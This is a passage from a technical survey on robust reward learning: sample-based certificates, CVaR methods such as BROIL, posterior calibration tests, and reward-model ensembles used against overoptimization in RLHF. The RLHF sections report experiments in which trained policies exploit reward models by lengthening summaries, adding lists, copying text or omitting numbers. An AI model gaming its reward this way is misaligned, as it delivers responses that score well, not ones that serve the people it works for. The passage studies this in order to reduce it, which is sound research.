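The CVaR of the true distribution has these properties, but the program computes only the CVaR of the sample. Even for a policy fixed in advance, the sample value is on average too high (or at best correct), because the program chooses σ to maximize it on the same samples. Choosing the policy on those samples too adds more bias. In the earlier example of 1,000 risky routes, 59 samples usually leave at least one route whose bad outcome never appears. Such a route has a sample CVaR of 10 at ε = 0.05, but its true CVaR is −100.

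A larger sample fixes that example, but no sample size is enough for every distribution. Suppose one reward hypothesis in a million gives a return of −1 billion. That hypothesis alone lowers the CVaR at ε = 0.05 by about 20,000, and a sample of 2,000 has a 99.8% chance of not including it. The scenario theorem avoids this problem because it bounds only the probability of falling short, not the size of the shortfall. A comparable guarantee for CVaR needs both some limit on how low returns can go and a correction for having searched over policies. Brown and colleagues note that sample averages of this kind have known finite-sample properties, but their program doesn't compute an error margin. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

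Lobo and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for an agent that optimizes over the exact posterior. Averaged over possible datasets and true models, the chosen policy's actual return is at least as high as the value of the soft-robust objective. Their experiment used a finite sample and showed some overfitting. They trained policies for a simulated cancer treatment on 100 sampled models and tested them on 50 others. Putting more weight on CVaR improved the average over the worst 10% on the training models, but this trend did not fully hold on the test models, which they attribute to generalization error.

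### Experiments with BROIL

Brown and colleagues first applied the linear program to a machine that ages through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive, and more so as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set ε = 0.01. Maximizing the mean return gave a policy that never replaces parts. Maximizing CVaR alone gave one that sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR for a small loss in mean return.

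In a second test, the agent saw one demonstration that crossed only white cells of a grid, which left the penalty for red cells uncertain. With 2,000 posterior samples and ε = 0.05, the pure CVaR policy still took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells also carried a penalty in some samples. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the pure CVaR policy avoided red cells completely. The choice of reference thus matters for CVaR as well as for the minimum.

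The computation took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states, once the reward samples were available. Getting the samples can be harder, since Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically solves a planning problem for every reward function it evaluates.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to neural-network policies and unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy and scores the same trajectories under all N reward hypotheses. It then tries each of the N estimated returns as σ, since one of them must be the optimal value. The policy update weights each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, with extra weight if its return is at most σ. This requires N reward evaluations for each trajectory, but no more interaction with the environment than ordinary training.

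In one experiment, a simulated robot had to learn from three comparisons between demonstrations that it should pick up trash and stay out of a grey border region. The comparisons did not show whether being in the white central region was valuable in itself. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces of trash per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey region, while a policy trained on the mean of the same posterior collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. Under the mean reward, being in the white region was worth about as much as picking up trash, so the robot had little reason to collect trash. Many individual hypotheses penalized the white region, so a policy that also had to do well under those hypotheses could not earn its reward by staying there.

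In a robot-arm task, PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in a region of unknown value, compared with 13.5 for the mean-reward policy. It also spent slightly more steps at the target (102.0 compared with 94.5), but this difference is small relative to the standard deviations of 60 to 70. In the Atari game Boxing, it scored 23.9, and none of the five alternatives scored above 1.7.

These results probably overstate the advantage somewhat. For the trash and Boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ they tried, and the robot-arm and Boxing results use only three random seeds. The best λ was 0.8 for the trash robot and 0.3 for Boxing, so no single mixture suits every task.

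Training was sometimes unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained on CVaR alone had a lower mean return and a lower CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect the cause is that a hypothesis's weight changes abruptly when its return crosses σ. But replacing CVaR with a smooth risk measure gave similar results, so this may not be the whole explanation.

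### How the methods compare with the plain minimum

| Method | What it approaches as N grows | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum | Worst case over the distribution | V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β | One linear program |
| Discarding, with r/N approaching ε | Percentile optimum, if the removals are optimal | V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β, for a suitable r | r/d + 1 linear programs for batch removal |
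| k-of-N, with k/N fixed | CVaR at ε = k/N | Score close to the best possible, but no certified t | Many iterations, each with N policy evaluations |
| Sample CVaR | CVaR of the distribution | None from the program alone | One linear program with N extra variables, or policy gradients |

If fresh reward draws are easy to obtain, a designer can choose a policy with a CVaR or k-of-N objective, then certify a return level for it with 59 or more new draws. The lack of a built-in certificate is therefore not a strong reason to avoid these objectives. This approach also lets the designer choose the attitude to risk separately from the number of samples. Discarding makes more sense when the designer wants the percentile itself, has thousands of samples, and can describe the reward with a few features.

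None of the three methods helps much when there are only a few reward hypotheses. With five separately trained reward models, CVaR at any ε up to 0.20 equals the plain minimum, and at ε = 0.40 it averages the two lowest returns. Five models provide very little information about the worst 5% of a distribution under any objective. Some RLHF methods instead subtract a multiple of the variance across models from the mean score, which uses every model's score but does not provide a certificate either.

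## When the guarantee extends to the true reward

Every certificate so far concerns a fresh draw from the distribution that supplied the samples. The true reward r\* is a single fixed function, and the policy in use either reaches the promised level t under it or does not. A certificate therefore applies to r\* only if r\* can be treated as one more draw from that distribution.

### The true reward as one more draw

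The guarantee can extend to the true reward r\* if r\* came from the prior and the person's demonstrations or comparisons D followed the assumed likelihood. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is then exactly the distribution of r\* given D. If a designer draws r₁, …, r_N independently from the posterior, then given D, r\* and the samples are N + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. They are therefore exchangeable, meaning that swapping r\* with any of the samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

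The leave-one-out argument for the mean violation now works with r\* as the reward left out. The policy can miss t under r\* only if r\* is one of the at most d support constraints among all N + 1 rewards. By exchangeability, r\* is no more likely to be a support constraint than any of the samples, so

P(uᵀr\* < t | D) ≤ d/(N + 1).

The bound holds for every data set D, so it also holds on average over data sets. With nine features and 311 samples, the bound is 10/312, or 3.2%. It has no separate confidence parameter because this probability covers both an unlucky sample and an unlucky true reward.

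Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, explicitly assume both requirements in a problem where the dynamics are unknown instead of the reward. The real system must be a sample from the prior, and the posterior draws must be independent. They simulate a fixed controller in K sampled systems and prove that, with confidence 1 − β, its cost on the real system exceeds the highest simulated cost with probability at most 1 − β^(1/K). This is the earlier bound for a policy fixed before sampling. They consider the assumption about the prior not particularly restrictive, since physics often supplies the form of the model. Physics is much less useful for choosing the form of a reward model that represents what people value.

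The average failure rate can be low even when the rate for particular true rewards is high. In the earlier example, the shortcut crosses a red floor that is lava under 3% of reward hypotheses. Suppose the demonstrations contain no evidence about the floor, and the designer draws ten samples. The program chooses the shortcut if no sample penalizes lava, which happens 74% of the time. The promise therefore fails with an average probability of 0.03 × 0.74, or 2.2%, well within the bound of 1/11. But it fails 74% of the time if the true reward penalizes lava, and never otherwise.

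With an approximate posterior, errors can also cancel across data sets, because the posterior can be too wide for some and too narrow for others. *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025), an astrophysics paper, warns that a posterior's coverage can be exactly correct on average over the prior without being correct at any particular parameter value. Estimating the risk for the observed complexity s also requires information beyond the data. Garatti and Campi prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that a mild prior on the distribution of s is enough.

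### Sampling from the wrong distribution

Let P be the distribution from which the designer samples rewards, and Q the correct posterior. The program returns a policy and a level t. Let B be the set of rewards under which the policy falls short of t. The scenario theorem bounds P(B), but the probability that the true reward lies in B is Q(B).

The total variation distance τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, so Q(B) ≤ ε + τ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a bound with the same additive term for conformal prediction, a related method that sets limits using past errors. With τ = 0.10, a certificate of 5% from 311 samples becomes 15%. Increasing the sample to 10,000 lowers ε to 0.16%, but the bound is still 10.2%, and no sample size brings it below 10%.

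If instead Q gives every event at most M times the probability that P does, then Q(B) ≤ Mε. With M = 4, the 5% certificate becomes 20%. More samples do not reduce M, but they can offset it by reducing ε. About 1,250 samples give ε = 1.25%, so Mε = 5%.

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, test the second correction on a small control problem. They plan against 1,000 disturbances drawn uniformly from a square, then apply the plan when the real disturbances fall only in the four corner regions, which make up a quarter of the square. With M = 4, the bound on the average violation rises from about 0.2% to about 0.8%, and the measured average is slightly below the higher bound. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.75, so the additive bound would be useless.

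The density ratio M is finite only if P gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under Q. Heinlein and colleagues also look for one distribution to sample from when the correct one could be any of 25 normal distributions, with standard deviations from 1 to 2. The distribution that minimizes M has a standard deviation of 2.03, slightly larger than any of theirs, and gives M = 2.05. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 1%, they need a certificate of 0.49%. With total variation, no certificate is strict enough, because τ alone is 0.24.

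For normal distributions with the same mean, M equals √(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q), so overstating the standard deviations of nine independent weights by 10% gives M = 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. The reward program avoids this factor because whether a reward lies in B depends only on the single number uᵀr. If t is below the policy's mean return, a wider distribution with the same mean gives B more probability than the correct one, so the certificate needs no correction.

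A posterior that is too narrow is more dangerous. Suppose returns are normal and the sampled distribution has the correct mean but half the correct standard deviation. If the policy's return has a 5% probability of falling below some level under the sampled distribution, it has a 21% probability of doing so under the correct one. For a level where the sampled probability is only 0.16%, the correct probability is 7%.

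Neither correction depends on how far apart two rewards are. If a designer rounds the sampled weights to one decimal place and the true weights are not round, then τ = 1 and M is infinite, even though rounding barely changes each sample. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Shukla, Zhang and Xie use it in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment* (2024) for scenarios that each come from a different distribution, such as forecasts for a changing power system. Their program requires each constraint to hold throughout a ball around its sample.

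For rewards with feature weights, a ball of radius ρ around each sampled wᵢ changes the constraint to μᵀwᵢ − ρ‖μ‖ ≥ t, which is still convex. If turning P into Q moves the weights by δ on average, at most a fraction δ/ρ of the probability moves further than ρ, so the violation probability is at most ε + δ/ρ. An average error of 0.01 and a radius of 0.2 add five percentage points to this bound, and the wider margin also lowers t. This approach suits small errors in the weights, or preferences that drift slowly between data collection and use.

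### Wrong choice models and missing features

The distance between P and Q is hardest to judge when the likelihood is wrong. Suppose a commuter's new route has a reward 1 higher than the old one, but out of habit the commuter takes the old route 60% of the time. Under the softmax model with α = 1, this split implies a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the old route. After 1,000 trips and with a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.065, so the true difference is more than 20 standard deviations from the posterior mean. More trips make this worse because the posterior narrows around the wrong value. Drawing more posterior samples only approximates the wrong posterior more accurately.

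A prior can also exclude the true reward. If the model has nine features and the person cares about a tenth feature, every sample gives that feature a weight of zero. The program ignores any effect on it, and the samples do not disagree about it. (Reward models trained on the same data can also share an error.) A designer who thinks there is a 10% chance of such an omission should take τ to be about 0.10, even with a perfect sampler.

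Adding the feature with a wide prior raises the required number of samples only slightly, from 311 to about 336 at ε = β = 0.05. However, the policy may become more cautious, since the data may contain little evidence about the new weight. This remedy also requires somebody to think of the feature.

### Correlated and repeated draws

Markov chain Monte Carlo does not produce independent draws, even when the model is right. Ramachandran and Amir's random walk takes small steps, so successive rewards are similar, and it records the current reward again whenever it rejects a step. If it accepts a quarter of its steps, 311 consecutive entries contain only about 78 different rewards. Even if those 78 were independent, they would certify only that the violation is at most about 19% for d = 10, not 5%.

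The usual remedy is thinning, which keeps only every kth draw. The chain's mixing coefficient b(k) measures how much its state depends on its state k steps earlier. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes Yu's method of dividing dependent data into nearly independent blocks and using the number of blocks as the sample size. *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples* (Barrera and Gobet, 2021) extends learning bounds to such data, including many Markov chains, by adding a term that depends on the mixing coefficients.

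The same step works for the scenario theorem. If the chain has already converged to the posterior, the joint distribution of N draws taken k steps apart is within (N − 1)b(k) of N independent draws in total variation. So

P(V > ε) ≤ β + (N − 1)b(k).

The dependence between draws lowers the confidence but leaves the violation level unchanged, and thinning can make the loss of confidence as small as necessary. For example, if b(k) = 0.99ᵏ, keeping the extra term below 0.01 with 311 draws requires k of about 1,030, or about 320,000 steps in total.

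For a posterior over rewards, b(k) is rarely known. Lefringhausen and colleagues choose k by checking that successive retained draws have low autocorrelation, and then assume independence. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) justifies the same assumption by a long enough burn-in (the initial draws that are discarded) and effective thinning. But Lefringhausen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee on how long the burn-in must be.

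Reward posteriors often have several separate clusters, which makes this a serious gap. A chain that stays in one of two equally likely clusters can have low autocorrelation and still miss half the posterior, giving τ = 0.5. Testing the finished policy on fresh draws from the same chain would not reveal the error. Starting several chains in different places might reveal it, but they could all miss the same cluster.

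### Posterior-sample bounds on policy loss

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a bound computed from posterior reward samples holds for the true reward. They bound a policy's loss, which is how much lower its return is than that of the best policy for the same reward. Because rescaling a reward rescales the loss, they require the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to one. They run the Markov chain for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th, which leaves 495 rewards. They then compute the policy's loss under each reward. To bound the 95th percentile of the loss with 95% confidence, they use the 478th smallest value, given by their formula.

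Their main test used 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight terrain features, true weights drawn at random, and optimal demonstrations. A separate algorithm chose the policy. The bound on the 95th percentile was at least the true loss in 98% of trials, and the bound on the 99th percentile in 100%. These rates are close to what we would expect from exchangeability. If the true loss is one more draw from the same distribution as the 495 samples, its rank among all 496 losses is uniform. It therefore exceeds the 478th smallest sample, which is the bound on the 95th percentile, with probability 18/496. The expected coverage is 96.4% for that bound and, by the same calculation, 99.6% for the bound on the 99th percentile. The close match suggests that the sampler works, but the experiment drew the true rewards in the way the prior assumes.

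The bounds were also tight enough to be useful. With one demonstration, the 95th-percentile bound averaged 0.94, while an earlier bound by Syed and Schapire gave 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The earlier bound is looser partly because it does not rely on a prior and holds for every true reward.

Brown and Niekum then made the demonstrator take a random action 20% of the time. Their parameter c, which plays the role of α, sets how close to optimal the model assumes the demonstrator is. With c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than a worst-case baseline. At c = 50, they often underestimated the true loss, because the model treated mistakes as evidence about the reward. Earlier work had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so 50 was not an extreme choice. Brown and Niekum could see which values worked in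 the experiment because they knew the true reward, and they leave tuning c for a given demonstrator to future work.

Another of their tests breaks exchangeability in a less obvious way. They took the optimal policy for the true reward and replaced its action in up to 64 of the 81 states with a suboptimal one. With one demonstration, coverage fell as the number of changes grew, except for the 99th-percentile bound. With nine demonstrations, coverage stayed above 95% even for the most altered policies. Coverage probably fell because these policies were bad specifically under the true reward, which the posterior samples could not reflect. A policy may depend on the demonstrations, since the posterior conditions on them, but any other dependence on r\* invalidates the argument.

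They also improved a policy by changing one action at a time to lower its 99th-percentile bound. In their example, the new policy avoids a terrain that might be much worse than the demonstration suggests. The final bound is not a certificate for that policy, because they used the same draws to select and evaluate it.

### Recent calibration tests

Simulation can test whether a posterior sampler is calibrated. The tester draws a true reward from the prior, generates demonstrations from the assumed choice model, runs the sampler, and repeats this many times. A 90% interval should contain the true value in about 90% of runs. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) points out that an exact posterior always passes when the model is true, so a failure indicates approximation error.

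In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. Each grid had five demonstrations of five steps by a simulated demonstrator who followed the softmax model. They compared three methods. ValueWalk uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, while their own QVIRL and the earlier AVRIL fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. For each method, they also computed a policy that maximizes CVaR at the 10% level under that method's posterior. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100.

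| Method | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Return under the true reward | CVaR under the ValueWalk posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 36.7 | 14.0 |

AVRIL's intervals are far too narrow because it ties the rewards to a single estimate of each action's value. Its coverage was this low even after Bajgar and colleagues tuned it on separate grids to match ValueWalk. A scenario certificate based on samples from such a posterior would be badly overconfident.

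QVIRL's intervals are nearly perfect, yet its policy does noticeably worse than ValueWalk's in the worst 10% of hypotheses. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately. Each interval also covers the reward of only one state, while a policy's return adds up rewards over many states, so the error in the return depends on how the errors in those rewards are correlated.

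A better test for a certificate would examine the whole reward vector or the return. *Field-level inference under pressure* (2026), a cosmology paper, tests a four-parameter posterior as a whole by picking a random reference point and counting how many posterior samples lie closer to it than the truth does. For rewards, one could compute the policy's return under the true reward and under each sampled reward. Repeating this over many simulated problems would show whether the true return is equally likely to take any rank among the sampled returns.

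Neither Bajgar and colleagues' calibration test nor Brown and Niekum's coverage test used human demonstrators, whose true rewards are unknown. With real people, one can test the model's predictions on choices it was not fitted to. Poor predictions are a good reason to reject the model, but accurate ones are weaker evidence in its favor. In the commuter example, the softmax model correctly predicts a 60–40 split on future trips but still infers that the worse route is better.

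## How the ensemble minimum is used in RLHF, and what experiments found

Developers who train language models on human comparisons rarely have a posterior over rewards that they can sample thousands of times. They more often have one preference dataset and enough compute to train a few reward models on it. The ensemble minimum uses these models much as the sampled program uses its draws.

### The procedure

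The developer first trains K reward models, typically three to five, on the same comparisons. The easiest way to make them differ is to change the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Every model then scores each response, and the developer keeps only the lowest score. Comparing the scores this way is meaningful if the models have the same zero point for each prompt.

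Researchers usually optimize this score in one of two ways. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses from it, and returns the one with the highest ensemble score. The KL divergence between the distributions of selected and original responses is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so a larger n means stronger optimization. Reinforcement learning changes the language model. The language model generates responses, all K reward models score them, and the update favours responses whose lowest score is high after subtracting the KL penalty. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small.

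Both methods can overoptimize, meaning that the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. The minimum should help when the models make different mistakes, because a response that exploits an error in one model still gets a low score from another. The main alternatives are the mean score and the mean minus λ times the variance across models. A toy example with three models and λ = 0.5 shows how the rules differ:

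| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, −1 | 1.67 | −1 | −0.11 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 5 | 2.33 | 1 | 0.56 |

The mean selects C, and the minimum ranks B and C equally. The variance penalty selects B, although no model scores B above C, because it penalizes an unusually high score as much as an unusually low one. Under the minimum, a low score from any single model can rule out a response, which is a mistake if A is good and the third model is wrong about it.

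The minimum can also be a noisier estimate of quality than the mean. Suppose each of five scores equals the true quality plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s. The lowest score then has a standard deviation of 0.67s, compared with 0.45s for the mean. It is also 1.16s below the true quality on average, but if s is the same for every response, this shift doesn't affect the ranking. The minimum can therefore improve on the mean only if the models disagree more about some responses than others, and if the responses they disagree about tend to be overrated.

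### Ensembles tested against a simulated true reward

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) carried out the first systematic study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed a design by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the learned reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The five models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

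Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. In this range, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, and the mean showed it only with noisy labels. Compared with the average single reward model, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

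Overoptimization of the mean did not hurt its results much. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, responses selected by the mean at n = 12,500 beat those selected by single models in 57.8% of comparisons, and responses selected by the minimum did so in 58.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using several models rather than from taking the lowest score.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further. Some PPO runs exceeded a KL divergence of 150, although Coste and colleagues calculated this figure differently from the one for best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with η = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss in gold score. A single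 reward model needed η = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. With the smaller KL penalty, the ensemble results stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

The choice of rule also mattered more here. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean won only 50.8% of comparisons against policies trained on single models, while those trained on the minimum won 57.9% and those trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. The standard deviations were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the difference between the minimum and the variance penalty is not meaningful.

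Coste and colleagues also measured disagreement among the reward models during training, which gives some evidence about the mechanism. With noisy labels, the variance across models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized score. Optimizing the mean therefore pushed the policy towards responses that the models disagreed about. Choosing the reward model with the lowest validation loss would not have prevented overoptimization, since the policy trained on the model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while policies trained on some models with lower losses did. Increasing the ensemble from three models to four noticeably improved results, but adding a fifth helped little.

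### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues varied pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. The reward models learned from human preference comparisons for the first two tasks and from labels on single examples for the third. Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds.

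The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not. Models with the same pretraining also tended to overestimate the same summaries. A model gave its own chosen summary an average score of 2.88, while models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses much of the uncertainty.

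Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which this larger model scored the selected response higher than one from the original policy. The reward models used for selection have 3 billion parameters, and n is 64 for TL;DR and 32 for dialogue.

| Rule | TL;DR, fine-tuning seeds | TL;DR, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
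|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The average single model scored 85.3 on TL;DR and 77.9 on dialogue. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the minimum as inferior to the other rules overall, but it beat a single model in all four columns and trailed the mean by 0.5 to 2.4 points. With the smallest reward models on TL;DR, the minimum over different pretraining seeds scored slightly higher than the mean, 72.7 to 72.1. The researchers suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in that setting, which would make caution more useful.

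Their reinforcement-learning results cover the other three rules but not the minimum. They trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient η, roughly to convergence. The next table shows how the evaluator's score on TL;DR changed when they lowered η from 0.03 to 0.01, using the mean for the ensembles:

| Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
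| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

A falling score means that the extra freedom made the summaries worse. At 770 million parameters, ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds prevented the decline, but those that varied only the fine-tuning seed did not. At 220 million parameters, neither kind prevented it. The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, judge the responses. Overoptimization was more common by PaLM 2's judgements than by the evaluator's.

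They also looked for specific ways the policies exploited the reward models, this time using ensembles with different pretraining seeds and the mean rule. After training, about half of the dialogue replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid factual errors. Policies trained on individual ensemble members generally changed in the same ways.

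Taking the minimum would not have removed the incentive for these changes. If a longer summary gets a higher score from every model, its minimum score is also higher. This is common-mode error, which none of these rules can detect because the models don't disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where reinforcement learning can push a policy.

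### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The most important difference is probably where the labels came from. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results. If the gold model had an unjustified preference for long answers, longer answers would have counted as a real improvement. Flipping labels at random adds noise but does not favour any particular kind of response. Human comparisons can contain systematic preferences, such as the slight preference for longer summaries in the TL;DR data, which training can amplify.

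The two studies also measured progress differently. Coste and colleagues recorded the gold score and KL divergence at successive points in a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its KL divergence. Longer training could find a policy that exploits the reward model more at the same KL divergence. However, Coste and colleagues' run of 10,000 steps is some evidence that their result was not simply due to stopping early.

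The values of η in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the effect of a given penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. The value η = 0.01 worked for Coste and colleagues, but it may not be safe for rewards on a different scale.

Their results for the minimum conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles usually beat single models, and that the rules differ little in best-of-n selection. The minimum did relatively well with small or noisy reward models, and the mean did better with larger ones. This would make sense if the minimum helps mainly by filtering out the mistakes of individual models. As these mistakes become rarer, the extra noise in the minimum matters more.

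### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. For a given response, let p be the distribution of its uncertain reward r. With an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays a cost for moving away from p:

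r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + η KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice weights each score in proportion to p(r) e^(−r/η), which shifts probability towards the low scores. Substituting this choice gives the entropic formula

r̃ = −η ln E_p[e^(−r/η)].

When η is very large, any change to p is too expensive, and r̃ approaches the mean. When η is close to zero, changes are almost free, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and r̃ approaches the minimum. The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula as a series:

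r̃ = μ − σ²/(2η) + κ₃/(6η²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and κ₃ measures asymmetry. For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the mean minus λ times the variance is exact when λ = 1/(2η). For other distributions it is an approximation.

The approximation can be very poor. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score and two a low one. Suppose the high scores are 2 and the low ones −2. The mean is then 1.2, the variance is 2.56 and the minimum is −2. The two formulas give:

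| η | Entropic formula | Mean − variance/(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |
| 0.01 | −1.98 | −126.8 |

The entropic value always lies between the minimum and the mean. With these numbers, the variance penalty falls below the minimum once η is less than 0.4. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value that low. At η = 1, however, the variance penalty is not cautious enough about the two low scores.

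The minimum ignores how many models give the low score. At η = 1, the entropic value is 0.15 if one of the ten models gives the low score, −0.46 if two do, and −1.90 if nine do, while the minimum is −2 in all three cases. Using the minimum amounts to assuming that the lowest-scoring model could be right about any response, however many of the others disagree.

In this derivation, η is the adversary's penalty coefficient. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the KL coefficient in the policy's objective for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two need not be equal. With K models, the entropic value exceeds the minimum by at most η ln K. If both coefficients are 0.01, a value used in practice, the difference for five models is at most 0.016, so the entropic value is practically the same as the minimum. The variance penalty would then be 50 times the variance. Coste and colleagues mostly used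 a much milder multiplier of 0.5, which corresponds to η = 1.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give very poor estimates of the higher terms. Even the variance is hard to estimate, since its standard error with five Gaussian scores is about 71% of its true value. They also stress that the ensemble's spread has to reflect the actual uncertainty, which cannot be checked with the formula. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the entropic formula in training.

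### Experiments since 2024

Some later work tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trains policies on the lowest score from three scoring heads that share a single network of 1.3 billion parameters. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold model rated these policies about as highly as those trained on three separate reward models, and the shared design took less memory and training time. This is useful evidence for the minimum, but the experiment used the same kind of simulated true reward as Coste and colleagues' study. Models that share a network are also likely to share many errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a fixed network, were more effective than ensembles of linear heads.

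However, reward models that share a network can still give very different scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on Gemma-2B and trained on the same data had score variances of 3 to 14 on individual responses, and constant offsets between the models did not explain all of the differences. With disagreements this large, the minimum is often far below the mean, but we can't tell from their size whether they occur on overrated responses.

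The results in Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, are less favourable to ensembles. They compared several methods, including a three-model ensemble with a penalty for disagreement, though not the minimum itself. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to a reference answer:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Single reward model | Penalized ensemble |
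|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
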